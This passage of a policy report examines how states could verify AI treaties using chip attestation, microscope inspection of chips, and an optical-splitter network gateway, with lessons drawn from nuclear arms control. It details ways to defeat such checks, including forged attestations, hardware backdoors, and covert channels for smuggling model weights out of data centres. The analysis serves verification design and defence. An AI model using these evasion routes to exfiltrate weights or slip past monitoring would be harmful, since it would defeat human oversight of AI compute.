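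Suppose an agreement requires states to test whether their AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. The host won't hand over its model, and the monitor won't reveal its questions, because the host could train the model to pass them. A program in the processor's protected area could put the questions to the model and release only "pass" or "fail". The program would serve as an information barrier, much like the plutonium detector with two lights. The UK AI Security Institute has already used existing versions of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

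Baker and colleagues would also have chips sign *workload certificates*. A certificate might record that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that it produced a given output. A host could delete the certificate for a forbidden training run, so the system software would have to create one for every workload, and the host must be unable to switch that software off. A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software. In a more ambitious scheme, the chip would refuse to run forbidden work.

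### Where the monitor has to trust the vendor

The vendor could undermine this process at five points:

| Point | What the monitor relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuits that check, measure and sign | A hidden switch makes the chip report approved software while it runs something else |
| Manufacture | The factory, usually another company's | Someone alters the chip after the designers have finished |
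| Key creation | Only the chip holds its device key | Anyone with a copy can sign false reports on an ordinary computer |
| Update signing | The vendor approves only honest firmware | The vendor approves firmware that leaves some training runs out of the record |
| Reference values | The list of approved fingerprints is honest | The vendor lists the fingerprint of rigged firmware |

In every case the monitor would receive a valid signature. The vendor would not need its own motive to cheat, since its government might order it to. Baker and colleagues stress that the designer, manufacturer, data centre operator and user could all collude against the monitor under government direction. Ordinary security research usually assumes at least one of them is honest.

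The risk falls unevenly on the two sides. An American monitor checking a Chinese data centre full of American chips would have fairly good reason to trust their design, and would worry mainly about the host tampering with them. A Chinese monitor in an American data centre could trust neither the host nor the vendor.

### The case for using the chips anyway

The main advantage of using AI chips as verification instruments is that they handle the actual code and data. Instruments outside the chip measure things such as power use or network traffic, and the monitor has to infer the workload from them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Because chips have direct access to the computation, Baker and colleagues think features built into them could eventually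 leave the smallest margin of error.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to build these features. Companies that rent computers want assurance that the owner can't read their data, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) points out that attestation already provides some of this. AI companies could use attestation to prove to regulators that they are meeting security requirements. Warhead instruments never had such a market, so governments had to pay for every prototype.

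Aarne would extend attestation from single devices to a whole data centre, adding access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. This would need further research. Precise standards are just as important, because governments can't require or negotiate over a feature that nobody has specified.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more broadly for basing verification on hardware, because chips are physical objects that governments can control more easily than data or algorithms. They also point to the internet, where cryptography already supports verification on a global scale. They judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

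The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. Cryptography can show a web user which site is at the other end of a connection, but the user normally trusts the device that does the checking, and here that device is itself in doubt. One of the main schemes Harack and colleagues propose also uses separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Their report therefore supports hardware-based verification in general more strongly than it supports trusting a vendor's AI chips.

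### How well the protections have held up

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding evaluation. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. The record is better for phones. Publicly known methods of defeating secure boot on an iPhone now work only if the owner hasn't updated the software for several years.

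AI chips are harder to secure because vendors compete mainly on speed. Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a separate part of the chip that handles only security, but Nvidia's AI chips use a processor with broader duties. Experts also said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

A vendor can fix some flaws with new firmware, but fixing a flaw in the circuits means replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. One study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023.

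The host also has the chips in its own building, where it can physically tamper with them. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, academic researchers put a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then forge attestation reports and undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on the main processor. Intel and AMD do not promise that their processors will withstand this kind of physical attack, but a monitor has to assume that a host could carry one out.

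*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, published in April 2026, found that those treaties most need are the least mature. These include a reliable count of a chip's calculations, which would reveal a training run above an agreed size. The H100 has counters that could do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them.

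One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and once it ran out the chip would need a new licence to continue. Together the blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Nobody had built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough data centres had them.

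Ansari argues that AI chips need only show evidence of tampering, as IAEA equipment does, and need not be impossible to break. This standard is sensible for protecting against the host, at least if inspectors can examine the chips often enough. It does not protect against the vendor, who can build a hidden function into a chip without opening it.

Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have unrepairable flaws that hosts can exploit. They acknowledge that existing chips might be secure enough.

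### Making an untrusted design checkable

Baker and colleagues suggest that the vendor disclose the chips' design. The monitor would then confirm that the chips match the design and search it for weaknesses. If it found any, it would either have the vendor fix them or stop relying on the chips. The vendor might disclose only the parts that matter for verification. Some open-source designs for a chip's security section already exist, but the monitor would have to confirm that the section controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

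Vendors would have to reveal valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think this may harm vendors less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs. A vendor might respond that having its designs stolen by a few parties is still better than publishing them.

The software is more manageable. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, but the program that separates different users' work on a shared server can have only tens of thousands. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a program could be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. Researchers might also prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification.

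The parties could cancel the vendor's update key and let the monitor approve firmware instead. The vendor could then no longer slip in a rigged update, but the monitor could approve software for computers full of the host's secrets. Requiring signatures from both the host and the monitor would be fairer, though either could then block an urgent security fix.

Moving the key also relies on the vendor's circuits. If the permanent memory also accepts a hidden second key, cancelling the first achieves little. Simmons had much the same worry about the missile silos, where a sensor package with two private keys would have looked as if it had one. Creating new device keys inside the chip has a similar weakness, since someone could have rigged the circuit that generates them.

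Baker and colleagues propose that the host and the monitor produce the reference values by simulating a correct start-up together and recording the fingerprints. Both sides still need to trust the computer that runs the simulation, but checking one computer thoroughly is easier than checking thousands.

Correct reference values aren't enough, because the first program to run may report its own fingerprint, and a rigged program could report the fingerprint of a legitimate one. To rule this out, the monitor may have to physically read the permanent memory.

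The same approach can test the rest of the hardware. The monitor picks chips at random, strips away their layers one at a time, and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. The monitor then compares the images with the disclosed layout and checks that the layout matches the disclosed circuit. Chip companies already do this to investigate faults and patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, so the monitor has to assume that the sample represents the chips still in use.

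### What microscopes have found

The best public test of this approach is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), a German study that compared four chips with their design files. The team could not alter finished chips, so one researcher secretly made ten changes to the design files for each chip (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The others then looked for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

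The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and had software compare it with the files. This layer contains the *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Some of the changes replaced one cell with another, and the rest put a working cell where the design had only filler. The presentation slides by Puschner and colleagues give these results:

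| Manufacturing process | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, so a cleaner room and a better microscope would help.

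These are good results for such a small team, but the test was easier than a real inspection in two ways. The changes were at random positions, whereas a hostile state would choose the ones hardest to see. The study also assumed that the original design was honest and that any tampering would happen at the factory or in transport, so it checked that chips matched their design but did not look for hidden functions in the design itself.

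An attacker can also change a chip's dopants, the impurities in its transistors, without changing its layout. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues used this method to weaken a random number generator so that an attacker could guess its output. The generator still passed its built-in tests.

Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues replied in 2014 that a microscope could reveal changes to a chip's dopants. Different dopants make the electrical contacts above them look brighter or darker under an electron or ion beam, so a monitor who knows about the trick can look for it. But in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues expect uniformly good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

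Dorschel and colleagues also reanalysed the 2023 images. Their improved software found every change, including the three the earlier team had missed, and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. However, in all four manufacturing processes they found pairs of cells that look the same in the images but do different things. Most pairs were opposites, where one cell might, for example, output a 1 when its two inputs differ and the other when they match. Such pairs were more common in the processes with smaller features.

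They then designed an attack that used only these lookalikes. They swapped cells in Ibex, a small open-source processor, to create a back door that could give a program privileges it should not have. The images would not have revealed it. Designers can avoid the lookalike cells with little effect on a chip's size or speed, and a monitor could require this before accepting a chip. That requirement would not rule out dopant changes or a back door in the design itself.

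AI chips are far larger than the test chips and are made with processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres. The searchers spent about 36 hours imaging a little under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so at that rate one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Smaller features would probably also require finer images that take longer to capture.

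Baker and colleagues would speed this up by using many microscopes at once and scanning only selected parts, such as the security section. A hundred microscopes could image that single layer in about 13 days, and one microscope could image a square millimetre in a day and a half. But scanning only the security section would give the monitor little evidence about the rest of the chip, where a rigged circuit might send that section false information.

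Work on more advanced layouts is not very reassuring either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest using 7-nanometre chip layouts. Four teams, with a total of 23 chip designers, tried to leave no room for malicious additions, while three experts tried to insert them. The attackers could still exploit some weaknesses in even the highly optimised layouts. The contest used only design files, so it does not show how many of the additions a microscope would have caught in manufactured chips.

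Physical inspection is therefore fairly promising against a factory or host that alters an honest chip, especially if the chip has larger features. It is much less useful against a dishonest vendor, because random selection cannot expose a hidden switch that is in every copy. The monitor would need something like Brotz's functional comparisons, but for a chip far more complex than any he had in mind.

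### The dispute over the H20

China, as a customer, has already had to consider whether it can trust American-designed AI chips. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling it, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

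Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that adding back doors or kill switches would help hackers. The American government was more open to tracking, and its AI plan, published that July, recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, and that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool shows that at least part of what the Chinese regulator feared is technically possible, although it is not a back door, because customers choose whether to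 use it.

The regulator's suspicion was reasonable, though nothing it published showed that the H20 had a back door. Nvidia could not easily have proved its denial, since a signed attestation would have relied on the same chip and the same company. The Votkinsk rule against unconnected functions would not have resolved the dispute either, because an AI chip can run almost any program.

### The American bill on chip locations

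American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which would let the department choose among several methods, such as periodic inspections or signals from the chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so those being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before inspectors arrived.

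The most demanding method would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. In one common proposal, servers around the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within about 150 kilometres of the server. This works only while the device key stays secret. If a smuggler extracted it, a computer near the server could answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away.

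The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, he conceded that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

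By then congressional leaders were considering attaching the bill and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Beijing had already denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include three chip-export bills in the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the bill.

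Even if the bill becomes law, it will not provide treaty verification. It covers chips that leave the United States or move within or between other countries. Washington could learn where those chips are, but other governments would learn nothing about chips in American data centres. A chip's location also does not reveal what the chip is computing. The law might push vendors to protect device keys better, which would be useful in a later agreement. But it would also give China a concrete example of the American government requiring a way to track American chips.

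## Monitoring a data centre without a chip that both sides trust

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks governments should stop looking for a chip that rivals can both trust, because arms control specialists never agreed on one for anything complicated. In several proposals from 2026, he and his co-authors treat the AI chips as untrusted and monitor the cables instead. Each side uses processors it trusts and can see what the other side's devices send.

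### Glass in place of a shared chip

Data centres send most of their long-distance traffic as light through glass fibres. An *optical splitter* divides the light from one fibre between two or more others, so that each receives a copy of the signal. The simplest kind is made of glass strands fused together and has no transistors or software, so inspectors only have to confirm that nobody has added any. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes letting both sides examine splitters under a microscope or take some to a laboratory at short notice. It also proposes using optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, so that a device monitoring a signal cannot interfere with it.

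Suppose the monitor installs a device that calculates something from the host's data and sends the result to the monitor. The monitor supplied the device and so trusts it, but the host does not have to. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of everything the device sends. Since the host has the same data, it can repeat the calculation and check whether the device sent anything besides the result.

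### The gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world. For each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data, the gateway computes a fingerprint of the contents, called a *hash*, and sends it to the monitor. The monitor cannot reconstruct the data from the hash, but once the monitor has the hash, the host cannot substitute other data.

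The host could still hide a message in the way it sends the packets, so the gateway also cleans the traffic:

- A rigged transmitter could vary the light in ways an ordinary receiver ignores, such as its polarisation. The gateway converts the light into electrical signals and sends out fresh light.
- The gaps between packets could work like Morse code. The gateway holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
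- Each packet has a header, which contains addresses and other delivery information. A server that opens a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and its choice could carry nearly 15 hidden bits. The gateway overwrites such fields and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.

Some packet header fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack the connection. If either side chose these random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both have received the hashes, they reveal their numbers and combine them by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 from the host and 0110 from the monitor give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before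 seeing the other's. Real numbers would be much longer, since anyone could find a four-digit one by hashing all 16 possibilities. Both sides watch the outgoing packets through splitters to check that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

The hashes need similar care because the monitor's processor might send information through their timing. The host therefore adds a device that re-times them, and a splitter lets the monitor's processor check that this device did not change the hashes.

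The monitor could also try to guess what a hash covers. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical model chooses from about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the monitor could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could work out a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. Covering 100 packets with each hash would prevent such guessing.

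In Cankaya's later draft, the gateway also signs the hashes. The host can recompute a hash but not a signature, so to avoid the hidden channel that Simmons found, the two sides would need a signature scheme that doesn't use a random number.

### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. In Cankaya's design, the monitor could check the exchange months later:

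1. The question and the reply cross the gateway among millions of others. The monitor receives hashes of the traffic and doesn't know which of them cover this exchange.
2. The host confirms the hashes and stores the original data. It also keeps a list, called a manifest, of what each stretch of hashes contains.
3. The monitor later picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre.
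4. The host supplies the original data, the model and the technical records needed to repeat the computation. Splitters feed the same material to at least three separate computers. The host trusts one, the monitor another, and a third party the last.
5. Each computer hashes the data and compares the result with the hash the monitor already holds. It then runs the model again to see whether it gives the same reply.
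6. Each computer checks the exchange against the agreement, for example whether the model is on an approved list or the customer wanted help with something banned.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves over a fibre that both sides can read.

The host fails the check outright if it cannot produce data that match the hash. The two sides have to investigate if the model gives a different reply or if the computers disagree. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room. The monitor could rig its computer to disagree on purpose, since even a missing verdict conveys one bit of information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

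Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which both sides might distrust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer give such a chip the question but withhold the reply that the host claims the model gave. A rigged chip cannot fake a match with an answer it has not seen, but it could repeat a fault that it shares with the host's chips. For example, if one vendor had built the same hidden function into both, the same question could trigger it in each and the replies would match. The three computers therefore need different hardware and software from separate suppliers.

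### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the recorded traffic breaks the rules. A single random check finds no violation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all find none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. If *n* random checks find nothing, the monitor can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than 3/*n* of the recorded traffic.

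The limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. These percentages are the same for a data centre of any size, so more violations could go undetected in a larger one. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 AI chips would answer about 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.03 per cent is about 5 million. The rule is therefore good at limiting large-scale cheating but unlikely to find a single dangerous conversation.

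Repeated checks make steady cheating riskier. If 0.01 per cent of the traffic broke the rules, 10,000 checks a day would catch a violation on about 63 per cent of days, and almost certainly within a week. Cankaya's argument for deterrence relies on this risk, because he assumes that the host wants to stay in the agreement and cannot risk being caught even once.

The calculation also assumes that the host cannot predict which hashes the monitor will choose, that the hashes cover all the traffic, and that every check detects any violation present. If checks detect only half of such violations, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the screening software cannot detect a certain kind of violation, no number of checks will reveal it.

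Cankaya's fallback is to replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the host prove that it ran the declared model without revealing its data. With one published method, 100 AI chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 replies a day from a fairly small model, enough for a limit of about 0.03 per cent. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them efficiently reproduce the exact rounding of real AI chips.

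### What exists so far

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in a computer simulation, where it handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre can carry 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that most of the parts already exist. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to clean packet headers at high speed, and the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. These are good precedents for the speed, but in both cases a single operator trusts the equipment. Nobody has tested the mutual checking in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months.

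The hardware should be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips answering requests at full capacity would send about 600 billion bits a second out of the building. Parts that could handle 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, or 0.01 per cent of the price of such a data centre. That figure leaves out the guards and the evaluation room, and Cankaya had no data on the actual traffic in and out of AI data centres. The host would also have to store its traffic. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost €22.5 million per year of records in the worst case.

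Some hidden channels would remain even with the gateway working. Cankaya and colleagues estimate them for 200,000 chips at full capacity, on the assumption that the host controls every reply:

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the model's replies | 40 million bits a second | 0.1 bits in each of 400 million tokens a second |
| Number of packets in each release | 1,900 bits a second per cable | 19 bits every 10 milliseconds |
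| Faked hardware failures | about 1,000 bits a day | 13 bits in each of 96 failures |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more, unless the gateway also fixes that order and the number of packets per connection.

The wording of replies is by far the largest channel in the table. Rounding differences between machines can change which token a model picks, so a check that tolerates these differences lets the host choose between acceptable tokens and hide a message in its choices. At 40 million bits a second, the host could smuggle out a trillion-byte model in less than three days.

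Exact repetition would close most of this channel. Cankaya argues that such repetition is possible if the host records details such as its software versions and how many requests each chip processed at once, and he has demonstrated it on a small model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results each time, with little reported loss of speed. Until large data centres work this way, though, the gateway leaks too much data to stop a determined host from exporting a secretly trained model.

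### Who has to trust what

The design removes the need to trust the other side's processors, but a good deal of trust remains:

| Part | Who must trust it | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that computes the hashes | Monitor | The host recomputes the hashes |
| Device that re-times the hashes | Host | The monitor compares its input and output |
| Computers in the evaluation room | Each party trusts its own | No verdict leaves unless they agree |
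| Splitters, one-way links and cables | Both sides | Inspection, including in a laboratory |
| Walls, power lines and cooling pipes | Both sides | Guards, sensors and surprise inspections |
| List of data centres | Both sides | Nothing in the design |

Cankaya would have each side trust no processor that it did not make and assemble at home. Most countries could not meet that standard and would have to rely on an ally's chips. A splitter is simple to inspect, but the receiver behind it, which turns light into bits, is not, because it also contains complicated processors.

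### Data centres that nobody declared

A host could run a compliant data centre for the inspectors and a secret one elsewhere. The 3/*n* rule would not help, because it covers only traffic that crosses a gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design. In his paper on network taps, Cankaya argues that very large concentrations of computing power are difficult to conceal. That is a reasonable answer for the biggest sites, but less so for computing power spread across many small ones. The monitor would need another way to count chips, and an error in that count could matter more than any weakness in the gateway.

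### Work that stays inside

The gateway limits what leaves a data centre but doesn't control the work done inside it. It also doesn't restrict hidden instructions coming in, because ordinary questions can contain almost anything, so a host could order secret work through what look like customers' questions. A short answer could then leave through a very slow hidden channel, while a new model could stay inside the data centre for the host to use there.

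Cankaya also suggests that the monitor compare the declared work with what the machines could have done, to see whether they had time for anything else. The monitor could also have the host fill the machines' memory with random data and then ask for samples at unpredictable moments. A machine that had kept a secret model would lack the space for all the random data, so its samples would be late or wrong. Cankaya estimates that this check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips and hours for their storage drives. Early experiments are under way.

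Power meters are another possibility, but a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. A host could skip some of that work and use the power for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore assumes that the declared work ran, as well as that the meter is trustworthy. Power measurements could supplement the re-run in the evaluation room but not replace it. Research on such methods continues, including *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), on the electric current that feeds the chips.

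### Guarding the building

A gateway is useless if data can go around it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists possible routes, including radio, power cables, cooling water and vibrations in metal. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second by radio through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. In another, ultrasound carried 17 million bits a second through about six centimetres of steel. Cankaya's paper on taps called such channels negligible, citing rates of about 1,000 bits a second. That seems too optimistic if the host can hide purpose-built transmitters in its servers.

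MIRI recommends metal enclosures, radio jammers, power-line filters, sensors and unannounced inspections, and would tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers, but this estimate comes from a three-week survey. Nobody has tested all the defences together against a skilled opponent.

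The monitor's own devices also need guarding, because under Brotz's rule any device that the host's staff could reach unobserved would count as host-supplied. Cankaya wants guards of mixed backgrounds or cameras as well as seals. He concedes that a cheat could practise beforehand on a replica of the whole system.

The evaluation room needs stricter protection, because the monitor's computer there handles the host's models and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, so guarding it this closely is more practical than doing the same for a whole data centre. But a host with many data centres would need many such rooms, or a safe way to bring its secrets to a shared one.

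### False alarms

A check may fail because the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the screening software misjudged an unusual case, and the monitor can't tell which from the failure alone. If one in 100,000 checks of an honest host failed and the monitor made 10,000 checks a day, there would be a false alarm about every ten days. The agreement would soon collapse if the monitor treated every alarm as a violation, but if it grew used to them, the host could pass off cheating as a malfunction.

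Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what usually goes wrong, and agreeing on steps that reveal progressively more information until the two sides can settle the cause of a problem. He doesn't specify those steps, which is a serious gap because the host might have to reveal secret data to prove its innocence.

### Training, including across several sites

The gateway suits a data centre that answers requests, because the requests and replies pass through it. In training, most traffic passes between chips and never leaves the building. Cankaya would add splitters to the internal fibres. Doing this for the links between chips would add an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the data centre's cost. These links carry so much data that the monitor could record only random samples.

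Many chips also communicate over copper wires, and a splitter cannot copy those signals. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single group, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could happen inside one group without sending data through a tap between groups. Monitoring the copper links would need help from the chip or switch vendor, which brings back some of the dependence on vendors that the design was meant to avoid.

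A host could also spread training over several sites. The usual training methods need fast connections between sites, but a host could cheat over much slower ones if it accepted a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computing. If all the sites were declared, their exchanges would cross gateways, and the monitor could demand the data behind those exchanges and have the evaluation room repeat part of the training, though this would take far more computing than repeating one chatbot reply. If the sites were undeclared, they could exchange updates over the ordinary internet without crossing a gateway.

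## What the cases share and which practices could transfer

Splitters can reduce the number of devices that rivals have to trust, but they would still have to trust some devices built by one side or by a company under its laws. Nuclear inspectors and their hosts have faced that problem at least ten times.

| Equipment | Designer | Last alone with it | Who had to be convinced | Grounds for confidence | Status |
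|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Seismic Station | Monitor | Host, with the electronics sealed in a borehole | Both | Readable data; keys that tampering destroys | Trial only |
| International Monitoring System | Host, to common standards | Host | Other member states | Signed data; other countries' stations | Operating, treaty not in force |
| CargoScan | Monitor | Monitor | Host | Small image; host's own radiation detectors | Used in force |
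| INF neutron detector | Monitor | Neither, after approval | Both | Duplicates to dismantle; an opened canister | Used in force |
| Test ban cables and recorders | Monitor | Monitor | Host | Duplicate set to examine; host's own cut-off devices | Used in force |
| Shared instruments at Rokkasho | Operator, state and IAEA | Operator, with critical parts under seal | IAEA | Seals; signed data; separate gauges on key tanks | Installed under a safeguards agreement |
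| Los Alamos system, 2000 | Host | Host | Monitor | Tests on unclassified plutonium | Demonstrated |
| AVNG | Host, after a joint start | Host | Monitor | Tests on known plutonium, shown on video | Demonstrated |
| Mayak systems | Host | Host | Monitor | Source code and duplicates to examine | Planned |
| UK-Norway barrier | Both | Host | Monitor | Replaceable modules | Tried in exercises |

When a treaty in force relied on an instrument, the side that doubted it could usually check it against something else. Soviet escorts read their own radiation detectors after each scan, and American inspectors looked into a canister. The last four systems in the table, all meant for secret warhead material, gave the monitor no such check and never got beyond demonstrations, exercises or plans. We can't conclude from ten cases that the missing check was the reason, because politics and money also ended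 some of the projects.

In these cases, no company subject to one side's laws designed the main instrument for both sides. The closest example is the American vehicle scale on both countries' equipment lists for the missile factories, which anyone could test with a known weight.

An AI agreement with many members would probably depend on unattended equipment even more than the American and Soviet treaties did. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

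### A thousand devices from one company

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare their largest AI training runs. An American company makes 1,000 identical devices that record traffic in American data centres and report to China. It makes the same model for Chinese data centres, where the devices report to the United States. China therefore has to trust the company both when it monitors American data centres and when it hosts the devices in its own.

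Suppose first that American officials secretly alter 10 of the 1,000 devices, and that China picks 50 at random to take apart. If its laboratory recognises every alteration it sees, China has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would have to take apart about 260 devices.

Inspections are more likely to detect cheating on a large scale. If every device carries an equal share of the traffic, ten devices cover only 1 per cent of it, and hiding a very large training run would probably take many more. With 100 altered devices, the same 50 examinations would find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the general point that random samples quickly expose a violation involving many items. Warhead inspectors lack this advantage, because one false green light can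 hide a whole weapon. But the host would choose which ten devices to alter and could pick those that carry the most traffic, and even 1 per cent of a very large stock of chips could do a lot of forbidden work.

Now suppose the company has built the same hidden switch into all 1,000 devices. If China's methods missed the switch in the first device, they would probably miss it in the rest, whether China took apart 50 or 500. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state. Probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive, but a back door added during design, packaging or manufacture affects a whole production run.

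The practices from the nuclear cases differ in how much they help against each threat:

| Practice | Ten altered devices | The same flaw in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow function | Leaves less room to hide an alteration | Leaves less room to hide a flaw |
| Host-readable output | Exposes most leaks | Exposes most leaks |
| Manual fallback | Can reveal a false report | Can reveal a false report |
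| Sealed custody | Strong, if inspections are frequent | No help |
| Control of updates | Blocks changes made through software | Blocks new flaws, not existing ones |
| Random selection | Strong against large-scale cheating | No better than examining one device |
| Anonymous purchase | Some help, for standard parts | No help |
| Outside vulnerability assessment | Little help | The best chance of finding it |
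| Joint design | Little help | Strong, if both sides understand every part |

### Practices that work from outside the device

A *narrow function* protects both sides against hidden extras, because any part that the task does not need is suspicious. The task must be to answer a question that a simple measurement can settle, such as how much data crossed a cable, rather than whether an AI model is dangerous. The 1,000 devices should therefore be separate from the AI chips and do only one thing.

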